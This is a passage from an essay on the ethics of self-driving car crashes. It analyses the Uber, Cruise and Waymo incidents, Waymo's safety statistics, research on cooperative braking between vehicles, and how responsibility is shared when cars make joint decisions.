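| 4.2 | 80 m | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
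| 2.6 | 50 m | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to pass on her right |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 4 m | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Goodall's argument that a car should protect even people who are at fault applies here at a basic level, because this car could not recognise such a person.

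The designers had also written a rule for emergencies, defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or very abruptly. The car would hold back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

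That rule probably made a large difference. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 22 metres away, and the brakes had reached full force instantly, it would have hit her at about 30 km/h instead of 63. Tempe police estimated the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres.

Uber told NTSB that it held back automatic braking because it feared false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. This fear was reasonable up to a point, because sudden braking can endanger people behind. Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed hard braking. The designers therefore traded one group's risk against another's when they chose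 the threshold for braking, months before the crash. Nothing in the timeline of the crash itself indicates a choice between Herzberg's life and anyone else's.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car was then about 76 metres away, and fairly gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in 67 metres.

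### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

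It also traced her inattention to Uber. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, rarely checked the video of its operators, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had given the operator a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's unsafe crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

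Only the operator faced criminal charges. A prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing, and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

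The operator was there to catch the software's mistakes, so there is some case for holding her responsible when she missed one. But she had no say in the one-second delay or in the decision to have the software discard a pedestrian's earlier positions, and the people who made those choices faced no criminal charges.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The human driver left the scene. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise, the robotaxi hit the woman, stopped, and then started moving again with her stuck underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

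According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the car reached a top speed of about 11 km/h while dragging the woman. If it sped up and slowed down at steady rates, it dragged her for about four seconds.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The car therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

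The first impact resembles a trolley case in that somebody else's recklessness put the woman in danger. But Exponent's findings concern one victim and describe no manoeuvre that would have spared her by hurting someone else. The second movement did involve a trade-off. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

It is a terrible rule when somebody may be under the car. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying put has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and that driving off with a person underneath is certain to do so. The car should stay where it is unless it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. A human driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would never be that sure, and Exponent concluded that a human would have done better. An algorithm for weighing lives would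 not have helped, because the software had not detected that someone was under the car.

Cruise suffered much more for its conduct after the crash than for the first impact. According to Cruise, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees. In January 2024 Cruise offered a settlement to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had begun proceedings against it. In November Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped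 funding the robotaxi business the following month.

These penalties mostly held the company accountable to regulators. The car had no operator for prosecutors to charge, as they had charged the operator in Tempe, and the consequences fell on the company and its managers.

### A child near a school

The Cruise and Uber cars misinterpreted what they had detected. A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 poses a bigger problem for the theory of crash ethics, because the car seems to have detected the danger and braked promptly. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and ran between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of a Waymo robotaxi. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the robotaxi's speed as 27 km/h (17 mph), where the limit was 40 km/h. The girl reported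 minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 10 km/h before it hit her. Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation predicts an impact at about 23 km/h, but it appears to assume that the human was already driving at 27 km/h. A careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and parents dropping off pupils might have been driving more slowly.

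The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into this point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) frames the question as whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and whether it obeyed the speed limits. The two agencies' early accounts differ slightly. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while NTSB places it in a queue at a stop sign.

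Driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision. A 24 km/h speed limit ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from 27 km/h to 10 km/h is proportional to 27² − 10² = 629, while the distance needed to stop from 24 km/h is proportional to 24² = 576. If the robotaxi had been travelling at 24 km/h and had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped just short of the girl. The recorded speeds are approximate and the margin is small but, as in the example of the parked van, the important choice was how fast to drive before anyone was visible.

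The robotaxi was also empty, having just dropped off a passenger, so the conflict between passenger and pedestrian that dominated the surveys could not arise. Swerving might still have endangered people in the queue of cars, but neither agency describes the crash as a choice between them and the pedestrian.

### Two collisions that human drivers caused

On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car turning off the Old Kent Road in London hit a motorcycle. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards, but a photograph of the scene persuaded many people online that self-driving cars were dangerous. Waymo told the journalist James O'Malley that one of its employees had been driving the car manually. In the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, O'Malley (2026) adds that the employee had switched the software off while the car was waiting in traffic. If Waymo's account is right, the crash is evidence about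 a human driver rather than about the self-driving software.

In July, a cyclist was seriously injured in Miami Beach in a crash involving a Waymo robotaxi that was driving itself. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA. According to the report, the robotaxi slowed for a pedestrian and then stopped for a car that was pulling out. That car made a U-turn and hit the cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary robotaxi. Much as in a trolley case, several people were at risk within a few metres of one another, but by Waymo's account the robotaxi had already done the safest thing available.

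### 271 million miles without a driver

Individual crashes cannot show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo publishes the largest set of figures, covering 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. It compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the same places.

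| Type of crash | Fewer than human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists also partly address an earlier worry that self-driving cars might lower total harm while increasing it for people outside the cars.

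Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark from police crash records in the counties where its cars operate. They divide the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by the miles such vehicles drove there, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where robotaxis drive most. For Waymo's cars, they count every injury crash in which the car made contact, whoever was at fault, unless it was legally parked. They raise the human figure for injuries in general because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be roughly 74%. They make no such correction for serious injuries.

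Waymo's own researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the underlying data are public, so others can check the calculations. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the data to compare its cars with only sober, attentive drivers. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cars have driven little in snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

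Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. The US has recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

A fleet can also be safe on average and still have the same fault in every car. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

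### The options that nobody recorded

None of these figures shows how often a robotaxi has had to choose between victims. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a typical example from Los Angeles in May 2026. A Waymo car was slowing for two pedestrians fighting in the road when it was in a collision involving a bicycle. The report records that the software was driving at 19 km/h and that nobody reported an injury. In such a scene, the planning software might well have had to weigh the risk to the pedestrians against the risk to a cyclist. But these reports do not list the paths the software rejected or the risk it assigned to each person, so a reader cannot tell a dilemma from an ordinary collision.

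The safety statistics can miss dilemmas. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched human-driven vehicles either. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but if a robotaxi swerved round a child and forced a motorcyclist into a wall without touching anyone, the crash would not be included. Nor would a dilemma that ended in a near miss.

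Even if researchers confirmed that no dilemmas had occurred in 271 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 90 million miles, by the usual statistical rule for 95% confidence. At that rate, robotaxis covering the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year could encounter about 33,000 dilemmas. The real number may be far lower, but the mileage so far is too small to establish that, so critics who call trolley cases too rare to matter need other evidence.

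Better records could supply it. Germany already requires the keepers of driverless vehicles to store data on near misses and unplanned swerves. A regulator could also ask for the planner's alternative paths and risk estimates from the seconds before each event, and count how often every path endangered somebody. This would be fairly easy with a planner like the one from Munich, which scores each path separately. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may not produce a list of alternatives, so investigators would have to rerun the scene in simulation to find out what else the car could have done.

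## Three cars braking together: what coordination can achieve

In Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica, each self-driving car chose its manoeuvre alone. Cars that exchange radio messages could decide jointly. *Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) shows what this can achieve in nearly the simplest case, with three self-driving cars in a single lane and no room to steer.

### Why the middle car should not brake fully

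The first car meets an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can. The third car does the same after a delay. The only open question is how hard the middle car should brake. The published example uses these figures:

| | First car | Middle car | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap to the car in front | – | 12 m | 10 m |
| Delay before braking | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
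| Hardest possible braking | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

We measure every distance from where the middle car is when the first car starts to brake. The first car is 12 metres ahead of that point and needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so it stops at 45.3 metres. The third car starts 10 metres behind the point, covers 16 metres before it brakes and another 33.3 while braking, and stops at 39.3 metres. The middle car therefore has to stop between 39.3 and 45.3 metres. It covers 9 metres before it brakes, and then 18² / (2*a*) = 162/*a* metres at a deceleration of *a*. It stops within that range if *a* is between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s².

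If the second car brakes at 5 m/s², for example, it stops 3.9 metres behind the first car and 2.1 metres ahead of the third, and nobody crashes. If it brakes as hard as it can, at 7 m/s², as most drivers would, it stops after only 32.1 metres, and the third car runs into it at a relative speed of 5.7 m/s (21 km/h).

The middle car needs information about the cars ahead of and behind it to find the right deceleration. A rear-facing radar could measure the third car's distance and speed, but not how hard it can brake or when it will start. In the proposed system, cars broadcast their position and speed several times a second, and their mass and braking ability less often. The first car also sends a warning when it starts to brake.

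The third car could also avoid a collision by keeping its distance, so Sidorenko and colleagues' conclusion that cars must cooperate to drive ethically is too strong. If the third car started 17.2 metres behind the middle car instead of 10, all three could brake fully without a collision. At 72 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in only half a second. In a later paper, the same researchers argue that very long gaps are impractical in traffic. Their case for coordination is therefore strongest where cars deliberately drive close together to fit more of them on a road.

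### When some crash is certain

If no deceleration avoids a collision, the middle car has to compare collisions. The model defines the harm *H*₁ to a car of mass *m*₁, when it collides with a car of mass *m*₂ at a relative speed of Δ*v*, as

*H*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × Δ*v*

This is the change in speed from the Munich trajectory planner, without the step that converts it into a probability of injury. The harms to the two cars always add up to their relative speed, so in a single collision the cars' masses affect how the harm is divided but not the total. Without the injury step, two impacts at 3 m/s count the same as one at 6 m/s, even though the one at 6 m/s is more likely to hurt somebody seriously.

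The middle car then works out the total for every deceleration it could choose:

*H* = *W*₁*H*₁ + *W*₂*H*₂ + *W*₃*H*₃

The weights *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ express the "importance" of each vehicle.

In the second published example, the gaps shrink to 5 and 7 metres and everything else stays the same. Below 4.14 m/s², the middle car hits the first car and the third car escapes. Above 6.62 m/s², the third car hits the middle one and the first car escapes. Anywhere in between, both collisions happen. If all three cars weigh the same, the model's equations give roughly these harms:

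| Middle car brakes at | First car | Middle car | Third car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 5 m/s² | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| 6.7 m/s² | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

A compromise between the two extremes is the worst choice for everyone overall, and especially for the middle car. Its passengers fare about equally badly at 4 and 6.7 m/s², so the decision is which neighbour to involve.

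### What the weights would do

Sidorenko and colleagues say that the ethical principles behind the weights are outside the scope of their work. They count all vehicles equally in their calculations.

With equal weights, the gentle and hard options are almost tied, so a small change in the weights can change who gets hit. If the first car's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the gentle option's score rises from 4.7 to 4.9, and the middle car brakes hard. If the first car is an empty robotaxi with a weight of 0, the gentle option scores 2.3, and the middle car runs into it. If each car's weight is the number of people in it, and the first car carries four while the others carry one each, the gentle option scores 11.7, so the middle car brakes hard and the third car's passenger takes the impact.

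Counting people seems a better default than counting vehicles, since an empty car has nobody to injure. But the formula could just as easily use any other weights, such as a higher one for a police car or for customers who pay extra. In Germany, the 2022 decree would at least stop a driverless car from giving its own occupants a higher weight.

The proposed system is also open to manipulation, because the middle car gets its neighbours' importance from their own radio messages. A manufacturer could protect its customers by programming its cars to overstate their importance, much as a group of voters could exaggerate its preferences to shift an average. If every manufacturer did this, the weights would be meaningless. Somebody outside the companies would have to set them, or at least check them.

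### When messages get lost

Radio messages can be lost, so the first car repeats its warning. Sidorenko and colleagues estimate that, if it sends a copy every 0.1 seconds and a modest share are lost, the middle car should wait about 0.14 seconds before braking and the third about 0.16 for the plan to fail no more than 1% of the time. These delays are much shorter than those in the first example and would widen its safe range to between 3.8 and 6.7 m/s², though full braking would still end in a light rear collision.

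*Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024) compares two ways of reacting when the plan does fail. In ordinary emergency braking, the middle and third cars each brake fully as soon as a warning arrives. In coordinated braking, they wait until times they agreed on beforehand, and the middle car then brakes at a reduced rate. The wait makes it more likely that both cars have received the warning.

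Suppose, with invented figures, that each car misses 20% of the copies. If the agreed time allows for one copy, the chance that both cars have received it is 64%. If it allows for three, the chance that both have received at least one is 98%, but the cars drive on at full speed for another 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s, that uses up 4 metres of the 10-metre gap.

Waiting can therefore backfire. Suppose the third car receives the first copy of the warning and waits for the agreed time, 0.3 seconds after the first car began to brake. The middle car misses three copies, receives the fourth and immediately brakes fully, as it would without any agreement. The third car is then 4 metres closer to the middle car than if it had braked at once. The plan also fails if the middle car receives the warning and brakes gently, as planned for when the third car is braking too, but the third car has received nothing.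 When the plan fails, the cars are no worse off than in ordinary braking only if both miss the agreed times, because each then brakes fully when a warning arrives.

The researchers decide whether an agreement is worth having by calculating the risk across every combination of times at which the two cars might receive the warning. They require the risk to be no greater with coordination than without it. They test this on three examples, all with equal weights.

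| Example | Measure | Ordinary braking | Coordinated braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance of no crash | Over 80% | 100% |
| 2 | Risk | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Chance of no crash | About 15% | 94% |
| 3 | Chance of no crash | 1.8% | 0% |
| 3 | Chance that harm stays at or below 2 | 1.8% | 88.7% |

In the first example, the middle car can brake at any rate from 3.9 to 6.8 m/s² and be certain to avoid a crash. In the second, the cars agree to brake when the first copy should arrive, so no car waits for a repeat. If the middle car braked fully under this agreement, the risk would be the same as in ordinary braking, so the fourteenfold reduction comes entirely from the middle car braking less hard.

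In the third example, coordination lowers the risk but makes a collision certain, whereas ordinary braking leaves a 1.8% chance of escaping unharmed. Sidorenko and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to prefer ordinary braking for such a small chance, and suggest asking how likely the harm is to stay below a tolerable level. This seems right, because every crash in the example exceeds a harm of 2 with ordinary braking, while nearly nine in ten stay within it with coordination. But a regulator who judged the system by its number of crashes would reject it.

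However, the requirement about risk is incomplete because it applies only to the total. In the example with gaps of 5 and 7 metres, if the middle car brakes fully, the total harm is 5.2, all of it to the middle and third cars. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the total falls to 4.7, but it hits the first car, whose passengers would otherwise have been unhurt. The agreement makes them worse off. The German ethics commission required everyone's risk to fall equally. An agreement between cars might meet that condition over many journeys, if each car is sometimes first and sometimes third, but not in a single emergency.

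The calculations also treat the arrival of messages as the only uncertainty, although much else would go wrong on a road. They assume the cars know their positions exactly, and they omit cameras and radar, which would often detect a braking car before a radio message arrived.

### Cars built to different rules

So far, all three cars have used the same weights. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) describes a harder case, in which cars on a collision course may have to agree on which of them leaves its safe path, even though cars from different countries may have different ethical rules built in.

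Two sensible rules can produce a terrible result when two cars follow different ones. Suppose two cars are heading towards each other on a narrow road, and one must swerve into a ditch to avoid a head-on crash. Car A's rule is that the car with fewer passengers swerves. Car B's rule is that the car that strayed from its lane swerves.

| Situation | Car A's rule | Car B's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
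| A carries one person; B carries three and strayed | A swerves | B swerves | Both end up in a ditch |
| A carries three people and strayed; B carries one | B swerves | A swerves | Head-on crash |

If both cars followed the same one of these two rules, exactly one would swerve each time. For the people on board, it matters more here that the cars share a rule than which rule they share.

The cars have hardly any time to negotiate. The waits of 0.14 and 0.16 seconds are for a one-way warning that needs no answer. If a proposal, a reply and a confirmation took 0.15 seconds each, a car at 20 m/s would travel 9 metres before the exchange was complete. Even with more time, negotiation would fail if neither car's rule allowed it to accept the other's proposal.

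A central controller, such as a computer at a junction, could decide for all the cars. In their survey of coordination methods, Mariani and colleagues find that central control gives the best guarantees of safety, but individual vehicles have no control over the decision, and most roads have no such computer. The controller would also need its own decision rule, which all the carmakers would have to accept.

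The remaining option is to settle conflicts before they occur. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of everyone in a typical encounter, then use a computer to search the model for situations where the goals clash. The developers would then show these situations to the people affected and revise the car's priorities based on what they hear. For instance, a car may pass cyclists at a legal distance that still intimidates them, and cyclists who see the scenario may mention noise or splashing water that the developers had not considered.

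Rakow and colleagues also distinguish actual conflicts from ones that a vehicle only believes it faces. In a believed conflict, a solution that satisfies everyone exists, but the vehicle does not know about it. In the first three-car example, a middle car without a radio faces a believed conflict because it seems to have to choose between its neighbours, although braking at 5 m/s² would spare both. Better information is enough to resolve this conflict. The version with shorter gaps is an actual conflict, so the cars need a common priority as well as information.

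A company can set such priorities for its own fleet but not for its competitors' cars. Traffic law already solves a similar problem at junctions, where drivers follow a shared right-of-way rule instead of negotiating. Legislators could write an equivalent rule for emergencies, including a default, such as braking in lane, for when messages between cars fail. They would then have to choose the weights that engineers have left open and decide who is responsible for a manoeuvre that several cars selected jointly.

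### Cooperative driving in 2026

Very little of this coordination exists on public roads. Some ordinary cars have V2X radios, including the Volkswagen Golf in Europe since 2019. The cars exchange warnings about hazards such as a broken-down vehicle, but each driver decides what to do, and the cars do not agree on how hard each will brake.

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that researchers still test these systems mainly in simulations and on prepared data. Some newer systems use language models to negotiate on behalf of the cars, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect. But each reasoning step adds delay, and a model can propose a manoeuvre that does not fit the road. Hu and colleagues also report that in MDrive, a recent simulated benchmark, sharing what the cars could see did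 not always improve their plans, and negotiation sometimes made driving worse in dense traffic.

They note that nobody has yet produced a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, that connects the cars' messages, agreements, rejected plans and subsequent actions. This matters for regulators because, without such records, investigators could not tell whether a crash resulted from a lost message, a bad agreement or a car that failed to carry out a good one.

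In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and moved back and forth without clearing the jam. Each car relied on its own sensors and software and could not communicate with the other brands. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that developers trained these cars to cope with human drivers, who behave differently from other robotaxis.

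Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* describes another case, in which the two cars met at a narrow opening in Austin and were stuck for five minutes until the Tesla gave way. Many viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in. In early November, according to a passenger quoted in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo waited behind the Cybercab.

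Mariani and colleagues say coordination should guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, such as a collision, and liveness means that something good eventually does, such as every car getting through. The cars in Austin achieved safety but struggled with liveness. At walking pace, safety is the right priority, since a car that is unsure can stop. The result is less reassuring for emergencies at 72 km/h, where stopping may cause the crash and the cars have a fraction of a second instead of five minutes.

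A car can sometimes avoid a collision without coordinating with the other car. In February, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin swerved away from an oncoming Waymo that appeared to have crossed the yellow lines, according to a video described in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026). The swerve worked because there was room and only one car needed to react. If both had swerved towards the same side of the road, they could have collided.

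Coordination faces obstacles besides competition between companies. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street in December 2025. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third had stopped in front of them. A Waymo employee had to come out to deal with them, even though all three belonged to the same fleet.

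## Two cars and four pedestrians: who is responsible for a joint decision

If cars choose a manoeuvre together and somebody dies, each company can say that its car did not decide alone. Naumov and Yew give an example of such a joint decision. Four pedestrians are stranded in the middle of a busy four-lane highway. Two self-driving cars, A and B, are heading for them and cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, go straight or swerve right. Car A would hit bus C if it swerved right, and car B would hit bus D. Naumov and Yew list who dies in each of the nine combinations of manoeuvres.

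| | B goes left | B goes straight | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes left | The pedestrians | People in both cars | People in car B and bus D |
| A goes straight | People in both cars | The pedestrians | People in car B and bus D |
| A swerves right | People in car A and bus C | People in car A and bus C | People in both cars and both buses |

If both cars go left or both go straight, they pass each other in different lanes and run over the pedestrians. If one goes left and the other straight, they crash head-on and the pedestrians survive. In the table, the pedestrians are also safe whenever either car hits a bus, although the other car may still be driving towards them.

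### What each car faces alone and together

Under Naumov and Yew's definition, an agent faces a dilemma between several outcomes if each of its available actions guarantees one of them and no shorter list of outcomes would cover all its actions. If car A swerves, it is certain to kill its own passengers and some of the people on bus C. Not swerving guarantees only that one of three things will happen: the pedestrians die, the two cars crash head-on, or car B hits bus D. Car B faces the same dilemma with the cars and buses swapped.

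If the cars decide jointly, neither has to predict what the other will do. They can kill the pedestrians, crash into each other, send car A into bus C, or send car B into bus D. They could also hit both buses, but that would only add a second bus crash.

By coordinating, the two cars can choose to crash head-on, which neither can bring about alone. If each picked left or straight at random, they would crash half the time and run over the pedestrians the other half. The crash kills two people instead of four if each car carries one person. If both cars are empty robotaxis, it kills nobody, and the German ethics commission's rule that people take priority over property would seem to require it.

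### A policy for each car or for the pair

Naumov and Yew then add limits on what a car may sacrifice. They give each action a cost, such as the number of people it is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If four actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and a car with a limit of 0 must choose the first or third. An action that is forbidden regardless of its results has an infinite cost.

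Under the policy that Mercedes briefly announced and then disowned, only people inside the car count, with a limit of 0. The car may not swerve into a bus, because that is certain to kill its passengers. It may go left or straight, because whether its passengers then die depends on the other car.

If only car A has this policy, it will never hit bus C, so car B must either swerve into bus D or accept that the pedestrians or the people in both cars will die. If both cars have the policy, the result depends on whether it applies to each car's action or to their joint decision.

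| Whom the policy binds | What the two cars can jointly choose |
|---|---|
| Neither car | Pedestrians, head-on crash, bus C or bus D |
| Car A only | Pedestrians, head-on crash or bus D |
| Each car separately | Pedestrians or head-on crash |
| The pair | Pedestrians |

If a policy of never sacrificing passengers applies to each car separately, it can therefore allow a plan that kills the passengers of both cars, because neither car's move guarantees those deaths by itself. The same policy makes the pedestrians' deaths certain if it applies to the two cars together.

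Naumov and Yew think Mercedes meant its policy to apply to each car separately. If the policy covered groups, a fleet might kill one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which contradicts the promise to save the person in the car. A company writing such a policy today would have to say whether it applied to each car or to the group.

### Who could have prevented the deaths

Naumov and Yew compare dilemmas with counterfactual responsibility, a concept that researchers on group decisions often use. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. The definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to argue against it.

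Naumov and Yew do not apply this test to their two cars, but its results follow from the outcome table. Suppose both cars go straight and the pedestrians die. If swerving into a bus was allowed, either car could have saved the pedestrians by swerving, whatever the other did. Both are therefore responsible, which is called diffusion of responsibility.

If a policy forbade both cars to swerve, neither is responsible for the pedestrians' deaths, which is called a responsibility gap. Car A could have saved them by going left, because car B went straight. But if car B had gone left too, they would still have died, so car A had no move that was sure to save them. The same is true of car B.

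| What happened | Both cars may swerve | Only B may swerve | Neither may swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians died | A and B responsible | B responsible | Nobody responsible |
| Head-on crash | A and B responsible | B responsible | Nobody responsible |
| Car A hit bus C | A responsible | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |
| Car B hit bus D | B responsible | B responsible | Cannot happen |

The middle column is troubling because, on this definition, a company can escape responsibility by removing its car's options. If company A forbids its car to swerve and company B does not, car B alone is responsible for the pedestrians.

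The test also leaves out the harm that preventing the deaths would have caused. Car B is "responsible" even if it went straight to spare a full bus, a choice many people would praise. So the test can show who had the power to change the outcome, but not who deserves blame.

Its verdict also depends on how we describe the outcome. After a head-on crash, either car could have prevented the collision by swerving, if swerving was allowed. But neither could have guaranteed that the people in at least one car would live, because everyone in both cars dies if both swerve. Likewise, if one car would still run over two of the four pedestrians after the other hit a bus, neither car alone could have saved all four, and the diffusion of responsibility would become a gap.

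Leaving the choice to chance does not remove responsibility. In another of Naumov and Yew's examples, an agent can kill Alice, kill Bob, or take a third action that kills one of them unpredictably. The agent does not face a dilemma, because the third action lets it avoid knowingly choosing a victim. But if Alice dies, the agent is still responsible for her death, because it could have guaranteed her survival by killing Bob.

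### Avoiding a gap

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to answer for a death, so designers might look for a way of making joint decisions that never produces such a gap. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, work out what this would take. In one of their examples, the president must authorise the launch of American Minuteman nuclear missiles, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the president refuses to respond to a nuclear attack, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, because the president could not be sure that both officers would turn their keys.

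Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all earlier moves, though several agents may move at the same time. Such a procedure has no gap if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can guarantee either outcome, whatever the others do. Naumov and Tao call this sole decider a dictator and the procedure an "elected dictatorship", because the earlier moves may determine who gets this power.

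A sole decider is enough because, whatever happens, that agent could have brought about the opposite. A sole decider is also necessary. Take the first moment at which any agent can guarantee at least one of the two results, and suppose that agent can guarantee a yes but not a no. As long as the agent keeps acting to secure a yes, nobody else can gain the power to force a no, and the others can act so that the agent never gains it either. The decision then ends in yes, and nobody could have prevented it, either before that moment or after it. This is a gap, so a procedure without gaps must give the agent the power to guarantee either result.

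The theorem's standard is stricter than road safety needs, because it requires someone to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If car A hits a bus and the pedestrians live, no car is responsible for their survival, because none could have guaranteed their deaths. This is technically a responsibility gap, but a court would not worry about it.

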